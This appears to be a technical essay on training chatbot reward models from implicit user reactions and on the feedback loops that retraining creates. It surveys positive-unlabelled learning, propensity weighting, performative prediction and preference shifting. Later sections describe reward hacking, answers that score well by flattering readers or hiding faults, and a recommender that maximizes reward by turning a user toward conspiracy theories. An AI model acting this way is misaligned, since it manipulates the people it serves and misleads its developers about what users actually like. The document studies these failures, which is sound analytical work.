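A very flexible model can also fail by fitting its training data too closely. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) points out that everything a recommender might suggest next is already in its training data with the label 0. A model that fitted the data exactly would score all of these items 0 and could not rank them. Such recommenders work only because developers stop them from fitting too closely. A chatbot's reward model has to score new answers, so it wouldn't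 fail in exactly this way, but a large network can still memorise which logged answers users copied instead of learning what those answers have in common.

### Silence as a weak no

Hu and colleagues, who built the television recommender, kept the 0 labels but gave them less weight. If a viewer watched a show n times, the label is 1 when n is above zero, and the loss is

w · (y − s)², with w = 1 + αn

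A show the viewer never watched has weight 1, and a show watched once has weight 1 + α, where the developer chooses α. *Recommendation Systems for Implicit Feedback Dataset*, a tutorial on the method, also gives the version w = 1 + α log(1 + n/ε), where n is the number of viewings and each viewing adds less weight than the one before.

Users rarely copy the same chatbot answer more than once, so in chat the scheme reduces to a single weight w for copied answers. The best-fitting score is then the weighted share of copies. With w = 4, jokes get 800/(800 + 800) = 0.5 and recipes get 1,200/(1,200 + 700) = 0.63. The weighting moves the scores closer to the true levels, but recipes still score higher than jokes. This holds for any w because the weight multiplies the odds of a copy by the same factor for both.

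Saito and colleagues proved that this loss matches the ideal one only if the reaction rate equals both 1/w and 1, that is, if everyone reacts to everything they like. The right scores here would require a weight of 16 for jokes and 3.5 for recipes. A single weight wouldn't be enough even if the reaction rate were constant. If users copied half of everything they liked, an output with a copy rate of 30% would need a weight of 3.5, and one with a copy rate of 10% would need 2.25.

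Rendle and colleagues' method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking or BPR, avoids labelling single items at all. It takes an item i that user u reacted to and an item j that she didn't, and it maximises the sum over all such pairs of

ln σ(z(u, i) − z(u, j))

minus a penalty on large parameters. Here z is a score that can take any value, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. BPR thus treats the log as if each user had compared everything she reacted to with everything she didn't, and had preferred the former every time. It assumes nothing about two silent items, so a flexible model has no reason to score them all at zero.

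In each step, Rendle and colleagues draw one pair at random and raise i's score relative to the other item's. The update has a weight of 0.5 if the scores are equal and only 0.12 if i's score is already 2 higher, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. They draw pairs at random because going through the log user by user would repeat the same user and item many times in a row.

Suppose each user in the example gets one joke and one recipe, and reacts to each independently. Then 24% of users copy only the recipe and 14% copy only the joke, so BPR learns scores that give the recipe a 63% chance (0.24/0.38) of beating the joke. But 32% of users like only the joke and 12% like only the recipe, so the joke should win 73% of the time. When reaction rates differ, BPR makes the same error as the classifier. A chatbot's log also rarely contains two answers to the same prompt, so most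 pairs would compare answers to different requests, and the model would partly learn which requests lead to copying.

### Removing the negative class

Positive-unlabelled methods estimate the loss on disliked outputs without having any examples of them. Let π be the share of all outputs that users like. If the developer knew which outputs those were, the average loss would be

R = π · L₁(liked) + (1 − π) · L₀(disliked)

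L₁(liked) is the average loss on liked outputs with the label 1, and L₀(disliked) is the average loss on disliked outputs with the label 0. A positive-only log can't supply the last term directly. But liked and disliked outputs together make up all outputs, so

L₀(all) = π · L₀(liked) + (1 − π) · L₀(disliked)

Solving this for the disliked part and substituting it into R gives

R = π · L₁(liked) − π · L₀(liked) + L₀(all)

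The rewritten formula has no term that requires a disliked output. It counts every output as disliked, then uses the liked ones to remove the dislikes wrongly assigned to them and add likes instead. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) starts from this formula, which comes from earlier work.

The method treats outputs without a reaction as a mixture of liked and disliked outputs in known proportions. It requires the value of π and assumes a constant reaction rate, meaning that the outputs with a reaction are a fair sample of all liked outputs.

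In the example, users like 1,400 of the 2,000 outputs, so π = 0.7. The 500 copies stand for 1,400 liked outputs, so each copy counts as 2.8 yeses and 1 − 2.8 = −1.8 noes. Each silent output counts as one no. The jokes get 560 yeses and 440 noes, so they score 0.56. The recipes get 840 yeses and 160 noes, so they score 0.84. The average score is now correct at 0.7, but the recipes still wrongly rank above the jokes, because the method spread the missing likes in proportion to copies when most of those likes were for jokes.

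A developer can easily compute L₀(all) on the wrong outputs. Kiryo and colleagues assume the two-sample design, in which, as *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) stresses, the unlabelled sample represents the general population. For a usage log, the unlabelled sample must therefore be the whole log, including the copied outputs already used as positives. The silent outputs alone contain too few liked ones (900 out of 1,500, or 60%, compared with 70% in the whole log). Using only them would change the scores to 0.53 for jokes and 0.90 for recipes, which exaggerates the difference.

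When its assumptions hold, the method can do better than real negatives. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that, for models of limited flexibility, it is likely to beat ordinary training when

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋

where n₊, nᵤ and n₋ are the numbers of positive, unlabelled and negative examples. With π = 0.5, 100,000 reactions and ten million logged outputs, a developer would need about 69,000 labelled negatives to match it. This is a strong argument for using logs, but it depends on a constant reaction rate.

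### Losses below zero

The true loss can't be negative, but its estimate can, because the estimate gives the "no" loss on each copied output a negative weight. The model can lower the estimate by making that loss as large as possible, which means giving copied outputs very high scores. This does no harm as long as the model has to give similar outputs similar scores, because silent outputs then get high scores too, which raises the estimate again.

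This restraint fails when a network memorises the log. Suppose the network scores each of the 500 copied outputs at 0.99 and each of the 1,500 outputs with no reaction at 0.01. The estimated loss is then about −2.1. With scores of 0.999 and 0.001, the loss falls to about −3.1, and it has no lower limit. Training would keep pushing the scores closer to 0 and 1, although the network has learned only which outputs people copied.

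Kiryo and colleagues noticed that the impossible value comes from one part of the formula. The difference L₀(all) − π · L₀(liked) estimates the loss on disliked outputs, which can't be below zero, so they put a floor under it:

R̃ = π · L₁(liked) + max(0, L₀(all) − π · L₀(liked))

For the memorising network, this floor replaces a value of about −2.1 with zero. The remaining loss is 0.007, which is still nearly perfect, so the floor removes the incentive to push the value further below zero but does not discourage memorisation. The training procedure addresses this as it works through the data in small batches. When the estimated loss on disliked outputs in a batch falls below a set tolerance, it takes a step that raises the estimate.

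Kiryo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with even digits as positives. They used 100 labelled positives, 59,900 unlabelled images and a network with far more parameters than labelled examples. Without the floor, the training loss fell below zero while the loss on new images rose. The non-negative version ended with the lowest loss on new images, below that of ordinary training with 100 positives and 50 true negatives.

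The floor can only raise the estimate, so the estimate is too high on average. Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, provided the true loss on disliked outputs stays above zero. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the method to data where one class is much larger than the other and some hidden positives look much like negatives, as one would expect in a log where hearts are rare.

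The repair addresses overfitting, but it can't correct for a false assumption about reaction rates. For the selective copiers of the previous section, assuming a constant rate implied that 142% of users like the factual answers. Under the same assumption, the method would count 1,000 factual answers as about 1,415 yeses and −415 noes. The uncorrected loss would then fall without limit even with unlimited data and no memorisation.

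### Robot rewards in 2019 and 2020

Roboticists used positive-unlabelled learning for reward models several years before anyone applied it to chatbot logs. In one common way of teaching a robot by example, a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the robot's, and the robot earns reward for behaviour that looks like the expert's. Everything the robot does is labelled as a negative example. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that these labels become wrong as the robot improves, because some of its attempts succeed. The classifier then relies on irrelevant details of the scene to tell the two apart. Xu and Denil instead treated the robot's attempts as unlabelled and used Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative loss.

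Xu and Denil also used the method against reward hacking. Their reward model, trained on annotated situations, sometimes gave absurdly high scores to situations unlike the annotated ones. They trained a second model to recognise where the scores were reliable, using the annotated situations as positives and the robot's experience as unlabelled examples. They set the reward to zero wherever the second model classified a score as unreliable.

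*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) used stored recordings of a simulated robot arm. On a sliding task, giving demonstrations a reward of 1 and everything else 0 led to an average return of 58. A trained reward model that still treated unlabelled recordings as negatives led to 173, and the positive-unlabelled version led to 214. Training on the true rewards led to 312.

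These problems suit the method better than usage logs do. Żołna and colleagues selected each successful recording as a demonstration with probability 1/16, so the reaction rate was constant by design. Success also depended only on whether the arm completed its task, so no user's taste or habits could affect the label.

### Dividing by a known reaction rate

If the developer knows t(x) for each output, each reaction can count in proportion to how rare reactions are. Let Y be 1 if the output got a reaction and 0 otherwise. Saito and colleagues use the loss

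(Y/t) · ℓ₁ + (1 − Y/t) · ℓ₀

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses for the labels 1 and 0. The output gets a reaction with probability r · t, so the average of Y/t is r · t/t = r. The loss therefore averages r · ℓ₁ + (1 − r) · ℓ₀, the same as if the developer could see what users liked.

Each silent user still counts as one no, but each reaction now also accounts for silent users who liked the output. Each copied joke counts as four yeses and −3 noes, and each copied recipe as two yeses and −1 no. Out of 1,000 each, jokes get 800 yeses and recipes get 600, so both scores are correct. If t is constant, the formula becomes the positive-unlabelled one, in which every copy counted as 2.8 yeses.

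| Objective | What the developer must know | Score for jokes | Score for recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as a no | Nothing beyond the log | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Positive-unlabelled loss | Share of all outputs that users like | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Division by t | Reaction rate for each kind of output | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| True preference | | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The price is noise. The variance of Y/t is

r(1/t − r)

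and Saito and colleagues show that the variance of the loss for each output is this amount times (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)². For outputs that 60% of users like, it grows as follows.

| Reaction rate t | One reaction counts as | Variance of Y/t | Outputs needed to estimate r with a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 yes | 0.24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 2 yeses | 0.84 | 336 |
| 0.1 | 10 yeses | 5.64 | 2,256 |
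| 0.01 | 100 yeses | 59.64 | 23,856 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 yeses | 599.64 | 239,856 |

At a reaction rate of one in a thousand, almost every output counts as one negative example, while each of the few that got a reaction counts as 1,000 positive examples and −999 negative ones. Developers therefore need about 2,500 times as many outputs as they would if every user gave an opinion. A flexible network can also reduce its training loss far more by memorising the few outputs with a reaction.

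Saito and colleagues reduce the noise by *clipping*, or replacing any t below a chosen minimum M with M. With t = 0.001 and M = 0.01, the variance falls from about 600 to about 6, but the average estimate also falls, from 0.6 to 0.06. All outputs below the minimum get the same divisor, which again amounts to assuming a constant reaction rate among them. With M = 1, the method becomes the plain classifier.

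Estimating t is harder. In their test on a music recommendation dataset, Saito and colleagues estimated it from each item's popularity, as the square root of the ratio of its clicks to those of the most popular item. They acknowledge that clicks depend on preference as well as exposure. If we apply their estimate to the average user, an item with click rate p gets an estimated preference of √(p · p_max), where p_max is the highest click rate in the log. This narrows the gaps between popular and unpopular items but still ranks them by clicks. The estimate doesn't work for a chatbot answer that only one person saw, because its popularity can't be measured.

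The noise is worse for pairs. *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2023) examines a version of BPR that corrects both items in a pair, so its variance grows with 1/(tᵢtⱼ). When both reaction rates are 0.001, that factor is a million. The method's users control the noise by cutting off negative losses, but Ren and colleagues found that the best cutoff was always close to zero, which makes the method biased. Their alternative uses only pairs in which one item got a reaction and the other didn't, and weights each pair by the probability that the user disliked the item without a reaction. Its variance depends mainly on one reaction rate, but calculating the weight first requires an estimate of the user's preference.

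### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues try to learn the reaction rate and the preference together from the same log. Their method, ImplicitRM (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), trains two small networks, one to estimate preference, r̂(x), and the other to estimate the reaction rate, t̂(x).

ImplicitRM sorts outputs into four groups by whether the user liked the output and whether she was "active", meaning that she would copy it if she liked it. If she copied an output, she must have liked it and been active. A silent output, one she didn't copy, could belong to any of the other three groups, so the method divides it among them using its current estimates of how likely she was to like it and to be active. The last column gives the shares for a silent joke if both estimates are right.

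| Group | In the log | Share of a silent output | Silent joke, r̂ = 0.8 and t̂ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, active | Copied | 0 | 0 |
| Liked, passive | Silent | r̂(1 − t̂)/(1 − r̂t̂) | 0.75 |
| Disliked, active | Silent | (1 − r̂)t̂/(1 − r̂t̂) | 0.0625 |
| Disliked, passive | Silent | (1 − r̂)(1 − t̂)/(1 − r̂t̂) | 0.1875 |

Each share is the *posterior* probability of its group, meaning its probability given the silence. Wang and colleagues smooth the shares by adding a small constant ε to each of the three numerators and 3ε to the denominator.

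The shares then serve as fractional labels in two cross-entropy losses:

−[a log r̂ + (1 − a) log(1 − r̂)] for preference

−[b log t̂ + (1 − b) log(1 − t̂)] for the reaction rate

For a copied output, a and b are both 1. For a silent output, a is the liked-and-passive share and b is the disliked-and-active share. The silent joke in the table would count as 0.75 of a positive label for preference. In each round, the method computes the shares, then holds them fixed while each network takes one training step on its own loss.

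Alternating between guessing hidden labels and refitting a model to them is an old technique. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* names two earlier methods, SAR-EM and LBE, that work this way and allow reaction rates to vary. Wang and colleagues adapted their derivation from a 2024 paper on recommender systems.

### The unbiasedness theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that if the shares equal the true posterior probabilities, the preference loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss they would get by seeing what users liked. The proof comes down to the average value of a. An output gets a copy with probability rt, and then a = 1. Otherwise a is the true probability that the user liked a silent output. The average is

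rt · 1 + (1 − rt) · r(1 − t)/(1 − rt) = rt + r − rt = r

The theorem is correct, but its condition assumes most of what the method is meant to estimate. Calculating the true shares requires both r and t, and anyone who knew r would already have the ideal reward model. Saito and colleagues' proof assumes only that t is known, and a developer could in principle measure t separately.

The log can't supply the condition either. ImplicitRM's objective is to maximise the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the copies and silences in the log. It depends only on the product r̂t̂, which doesn't determine r̂ and t̂ separately, as the previous section showed. For jokes, the pairs (0.8, 0.25), (0.25, 0.8) and (1, 0.2) fit equally well. Without smoothing, if training starts at any of these pairs, the shares give the same pair again, so nothing in the procedure corrects a wrong pair.

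### What decides the split in practice

Training still ends somewhere, and the starting values help decide where. Suppose each round refits r̂ and t̂ completely, separately for jokes and recipes, with no smoothing. If p is the copy rate, the new values satisfy

1 − r̂_new = (1 − r̂)(1 − p)/(1 − r̂t̂)

1 − t̂_new = (1 − t̂)(1 − p)/(1 − r̂t̂)

Both lines contain the same factor, so the ratio (1 − r̂)/(1 − t̂) keeps its starting value throughout training. Training changes r̂ and t̂ until their product equals the copy rate.

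| Starting r̂ and t̂ | Final r̂ for jokes | Final r̂ for recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| True preference | 0.80 | 0.60 |

All three runs fit the log perfectly and rank recipes first. Any shared starting point would give the same result, because r̂ and t̂ rise or fall together, so the kind of output with more copies ends with the higher r̂. ImplicitRM's smaller training steps would change the final numbers but not this order. In this simple setting, the method ranks outputs in the same order as the plain classifier.

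Smoothing selects one solution, but for reasons unrelated to users. For any ε above zero, the equations for each kind of output have only one resting point, where r̂ = t̂. When ε is small, both values are close to the square root of the copy rate, about 0.45 for jokes and 0.55 for recipes. Training approaches this point more slowly as ε gets smaller, so the result also depends on when training stops.

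Real networks share parameters across all outputs instead of fitting jokes and recipes separately, so similar outputs get similar estimates. This could favour some splits over others. But Wang and colleagues gave both networks the same design and the same input, a summary of the prompt and answer from a frozen language model. Swapping the two networks would therefore swap the two losses and leave the fit unchanged. The objective doesn't determine which network represents preference, so the outcome depends on their random starting values and the details of training.

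This summary may still help because, by default, it comes from a language model that other developers already trained as a reward model, so it probably makes liked and disliked answers easy to tell apart. But the network for the reaction rate also receives the summary.

A developer could break the symmetry by giving the reaction-rate network only the prompt as input. This would build in the previous section's assumption that t depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Under that assumption, the logs determine the ratios of preference between answers to the same prompt, but not their absolute level.

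Finding the level would require further assumptions. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* divides the data into groups within which the reaction rate is constant. Learning is possible if every group contains some examples that are certain to be positive. For a chatbot, this means that every kind of answer must include some that all users like.

Restricting both networks to a rigid formula could also narrow the choice of r̂ and t̂. If each were a simple logistic function of the output's features, the log would usually determine the pair of functions, but not which of them was preference. The developer would also be relying on the exact shape of the curves, and there is no reason to expect real users to follow it. Wang and colleagues suggest specialised designs for the two networks as future work, mainly to model reward and reaction rate jointly.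 In their simulated logs, every liked output has the same chance of being copied, so the simulations don't test whether the method can separate preference from a varying reaction rate.

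## Theory: when the trained system generates its own log

The previous sections treated the log as fixed. Once a company releases a system trained on its log, the next log comes from that system's outputs.

### Outputs that never get a second chance

Suppose a chatbot can give advice as prose or as a bulleted list. Users like 60% of the answers in either style and copy half of the ones they like, so the true copy rate is 30% for both. In a trial of 20 answers per style, users happen to copy seven lists and five prose answers. The reward model scores lists at 35% and prose at 25%, and the developer sets the chatbot to always use the higher-scoring style. As new data arrive, the score for lists falls to about 30%. The score for prose stays at 25% because the chatbot no longer writes prose answers.

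*Lock-in* occurs when an early accident becomes permanent because the system stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. Greedy retraining, which always picks the style currently rated highest, corrects overrated styles but not underrated ones, so it can shut out the better option. For example, if the true copy rate for prose answers were 40%, a trial of 20 answers would have about a one in eight chance of recording five copies or fewer.

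The direct remedy is *exploration*, which means using each style some of the time whatever its score. The system should also record q(x), the probability with which it chose output x. The developer can then estimate the reaction share of a different system, which would choose x with probability q′(x), by averaging over the log

Y · q′(x)/q(x)

where Y is again 1 for a reaction and 0 for silence. If the old chatbot wrote prose 5% of the time and the new one would write it half the time, each copied prose answer counts ten times. If the old chatbot never wrote prose, the log contains nothing to reweight. The reward model will still give prose a score, but only by extrapolating from other answers.

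Exploration requires data and sometimes gives users answers that the system rates as worse. Estimating a 30% copy rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,100 prose answers, which means collecting 42,000 logged answers if only 5% are prose. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they explore a little by default, and developers can compute the probability of each answer. But the probability of one exact long text can differ enormously between two versions of a model, which makes the weights very noisy. Exploration, like randomised exposure, also measures only the reaction share p.

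### Interests that grow with exposure

In the example, users' tastes stayed fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied a user whose interests change in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, its distance from the starting point tends to infinity. The main conditions are that the size of each step is bounded and that, once the interest passes some level in either direction, the average step moves it further out by at least a fixed amount.

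They then simulated a recommender that showed one user five items at a time from a pool of 100. The more interested the user was in an item, the more likely she was to click on it. Each item had its own step size, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. When the step was positive, clicking on the item raised her interest in it by that amount, and seeing it without clicking lowered her interest.

Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing items over 5,000 rounds. Two had perfect information. One picked the items that interested the user most, and the other picked those with the largest steps. Two more learned from clicks while exploring. *Thompson sampling* draws a plausible click rate for each item and shows the items with the highest draws, while *upper confidence bound* gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown. The fifth chose at random. All except the random one soon narrowed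 to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The user's interests drifted fastest under the two recommenders with perfect information, followed by Thompson sampling, upper confidence bound, and random choice.

Exploration therefore slowed the drift without stopping it. But when Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the recommender that had access to the user's interests, the drift sped up, because the errors led the recommender to pick items with larger steps than those it usually picked. Larger errors slowed the drift again.

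The proposed remedy is to keep adding new items, so that the system doesn't have to show any item indefinitely. Random choice and upper confidence bound stopped the drift even when the pool grew only in proportion to the square root of time. Thompson sampling needed linear growth, and the two recommenders with perfect information kept drifting at every growth rate tested.

This remedy may not carry over to chatbots. A chatbot rarely repeats an answer word for word, but flattery and bulleted lists can recur in every answer. If users' interest depends on the style, new wording doesn't help. The simulation also assumes that exposure pushes interest outwards, which is the drift that causes the problem. In a simpler version of the model, interest settles at a fixed level if exposure pulls it back, and Jiang and colleagues note that findings from real online audiences conflict on which effect occurs.

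*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models the same loop for a system that generates its own items. In each round, a model produces several candidates, a user picks one that suits her current taste, and the developer trains the next model on such picks. Her taste then moves part of the way towards the new model's average output.

If the developer trains only on the picks, the loop can settle on any single output, which becomes the only one the model produces or the user wants. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". The loop settles on an output if the model already produces it most of the time and the user's taste is already close to it. More data wouldn't prevent this lock-in because, unlike the lock-in of the prose style, it doesn't depend on an unlucky small sample.

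Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in enough reference data, meaning examples from outside the loop, makes the loop settle at the same point wherever it starts. Their estimate of how much is enough is very conservative. Suppose users choose a perfectly matching candidate over an opposite one 88% of the time. The bound for one round of training then guarantees stability only if users' picks make up less than about 1% of the training data, although the loop may well be stable far above that. The reference data also determine where the loop settles. Wei and colleagues offer an algorithm for choosing data that preserve desired attributes at the lowest cost, but someone still has to decide which attributes are desirable.

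### Training on liking times reacting

Lock-in can happen even if every reaction is an equally good sign of liking. A different problem arises when the reaction rate varies, because a system trained on reactions is trained to raise the product r · t. Suppose training can increase some feature w of the answers, such as their warmth. By the product rule,

dp/dw = t · dr/dw + r · dt/dw

The term t · dr/dw is the gain from making users like the answers more, and r · dt/dw is the gain from making satisfied users react more often.

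When reactions are rare, p can grow far more through the reaction rate t than through preference r. With r = 0.8 and t = 0.001, raising t by only 0.0001 adds as much to p as raising r from 0.8 to 0.88. Because r can't exceed 1, better answers can increase p by at most 25%, while a higher reaction rate could in principle multiply it by a thousand.

The less liked answer can get more hearts, as with the plain and affectionate replies to a lonely user. Suppose answer A has r = 0.8 and t = 0.001, so it gets 8 hearts per 10,000 showings, while answer B has r = 0.7 and t = 0.002, so it gets 14. A reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will score B higher. B would still get more hearts if its t were only 15% higher than A's.

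A penalty of strength β on drift from the starting model limits the damage. Training then multiplies the odds of B against A by exp((0.0014 − 0.0008)/β). The table assumes the chatbot initially gives each answer half the time.

| Drift penalty β | Share of B | Users who like the reply | Hearts per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 75% | 11.0 |
| 0.0006 | 73% | 72.7% | 12.4 |
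| 0.0002 | 95% | 70.5% | 13.7 |

In the last row, hearts are up by a quarter, but fewer users like what they get. A stronger penalty makes the change smaller but never reverses it, and it holds back real improvements just as much. The penalty also weakens over repeated rounds if each round applies it to drift from the latest version of the model. Three rounds at β = 0.0006 then give the same result as one round at β = 0.0002.

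Dividing by an estimated reaction rate t̂, as in the previous section, would remove the problem only if t̂ were right for every answer. The corrected score is r · t/t̂, so training rewards answers for which t̂ is too low. An estimate from an old log is an average over the answers that the old system wrote, so it can be accurate for those answers but wrong for the ones that training makes common.

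For example, suppose t̂ = 0.001 is correct for the old system, whose answers 80% of users liked. Training then lowers r from 0.80 to 0.76 and raises t from 0.001 to 0.0011. The reaction share rises from 0.0008 to 0.000836, and dividing by the old t̂ gives an estimated preference of 83.6%. The developer therefore sees a gain of 3.6 percentage points, although preference has fallen by four.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) attributes such mistakes to developers' common assumption that a user's reaction depends on what she is looking at and not on the algorithm that produced it. If this were true, an old log could still be used to predict her behaviour under a new system.

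One response is to train on on-policy data, which come from the current version of the model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this for its suggestions. Fresh data keep the estimate of p accurate for the answers the system now writes, which prevents errors such as overrating a style that nobody has tried. But they don't separate r from t. In the example with A and B, on-policy data would confirm that B gets more hearts, so training would move towards B more reliably. To detect the fall in liking, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users what they thought.

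### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that affect their own outcomes. In one example, a bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. D(θ) denotes the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

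A model can then be good in two senses. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if its loss on the data it produces is lower than any other model's loss on the data that other model produces.

Their one-dimensional example, retold for a news app, shows the difference. Readers left to themselves would click on 70% of travel stories and 30% of sports stories. The app has a single parameter θ and predicts click rates of 0.5 + θ for travel and 0.5 − θ for sport. It displays stories more prominently when it expects more clicks, which changes the true click rates to

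0.7 + 0.2θ for travel and 0.3 − 0.2θ for sport

Retraining sets θ to match the latest click rates, so each new value is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the old one. Starting from zero, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At 0.25, the app predicts that readers will click on 75% of travel stories, and they do. The model is stable, and its predictions are accurate because its display choices help make them true.

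The optimal value is θ = 1/3. The app then predicts 83% for travel stories, and readers click on about 77%. Although its predictions are biased, its average squared error on individual clicks is 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.188. Clicks are more predictable at a rate of 77% than at 75%, and this reduces the error by more than the bias adds. Neither model gives the 70% click rate that readers would have without the app's influence.

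Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold together:

- The data respond gently to the model. The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can move, in a standard measure of distance between distributions, for each unit of change in θ.
- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes by at most L for each unit of change in the model or the data.
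- The loss curves upwards with strength at least γ everywhere, and ε is less than γ/L.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. In the news app, the distance falls to a fifth each time. The same theory bounds the gap between stable and optimal models by a multiple of ε/γ, so the gap is small when the system has little influence.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose users give hearts to emoji only when emoji are rare. A model that predicts few hearts for emoji rarely uses them, so users give them hearts. The retrained model then predicts many hearts and uses emoji everywhere, so users stop, and the cycle starts again. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the same three conditions for guaranteeing that retraining settles.

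Language models probably don't satisfy these conditions in general. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that a small change in a reward model can greatly change which language model scores best, so the data may also change sharply. For example, if a chatbot sends the highest-scoring of several drafts, a difference of 0.001 in the scores can decide which draft every user gets. A drift penalty makes these changes more gradual, which should help. If the conditions fail, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but the loop may still converge.

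### Results for strong influence

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo from the same year that drops all conditions on how data respond to the model. The developer trains with a *no-regret* algorithm, whose average loss comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Picking at random from all the versions deployed so far then gives a mixture that is approximately stable. According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. In the emoji example, the mixture would stay near the point where users stop giving hearts, rather than swing between extremes.

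Optimal models are harder to reach than stable ones. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier retraining methods in its field aimed only for stable behaviour, which can be suboptimal. It proposes a method that aims for the optimum.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining converges to when a system strongly influences its users. In his main model, the average outcome for item x is

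s(x) + b · f(x)

Here f(x) is the system's prediction, b is the strength of its influence, and s(x) is a *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that the system doesn't affect. For a video site, the outcome could be watch time and the stable signal could reflect the video's quality. If b is between −1 and 1, retraining converges to s(x)/(1 − b). This multiplies every item's signal by the same number, so their order and ratios stay the same. Adding a penalty δ · f(x)² to the training loss changes the limit to s(x)/(1 + δ − b), and retraining then converges for any positive b if δ is greater than b − 1.

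This is more encouraging than the earlier theory, but it relies on influence being equal across items. Suppose a documentary has a stable signal of 4 minutes and an influence of 0.2, while a gossip video has a signal of 2 minutes and an influence of 0.7, because people watch gossip mainly when the site promotes it. Retraining converges to 4/0.8 = 5 minutes for the documentary and 2/0.3 = 6.7 for the gossip video, which reverses their order. With δ = 1, the limits are 2.2 and 1.5 minutes, so the order is correct but both predictions are too low.

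Hardt also shows how to recover the signal without waiting for convergence. If the site starts by predicting zero and retrains twice without a penalty, its predictions for the gossip video go from 0 to 2 to 3.4 minutes. The second change is 0.7 times the first, so the influence is 0.7, and subtracting its effect leaves the signal of 2 minutes. This works only if users' behaviour doesn't shift for other reasons between rounds. All of Hardt's results require every type of output to keep appearing, so they depend on exploration.

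When a log records only heart reactions, even perfectly removing the system's influence from it would recover how often users give hearts, not what they prefer. Performative prediction explains when the loop of training and logging settles, but it could settle on behavior users don't prefer, such as a chatbot ending every message with a farewell.

### Whose preferences count

If a system can change what its users like, r(x) depends on when the developer measures it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions so that an action can change both the situation and the reward function the person uses to judge it.

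The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step does best by converting him. Recommenders that maximize total clicks over time have this kind of objective, since each click reflects the user's taste at that moment.

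Using Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but the same rule can do harm. If the developer trained the reward model after Bob had become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under that model would keep him believing the theories and pull him back if he changed his mind. Periodic retraining wouldn't necessarily free him, because he would keep asking for more of the same content while he held those beliefs.

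Acting on someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

They compare eight possible objectives, and each has a serious cost.

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
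|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or leave the person unhappy |
| Those they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better ones, and can still reward influence |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
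| The person's now, counting only the next step | Still allows quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Every set they could come to have, each of which must favour the system over inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback as close to optimizing for the person's final preferences, because people judge answers after reading them. An answer can therefore score well by flattering the reader or hiding its faults. Hearts have the same weakness, since users also press them after reading.

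A common proposal is to shorten the horizon, the period over which the system maximizes reward, so that slow changes in people can't increase that reward. This removes some incentives, such as the one to convert Bob, which raises reward only from the third step. But clickbait works within a single step and reduces trust only later, so no single horizon prevents both kinds of influence. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

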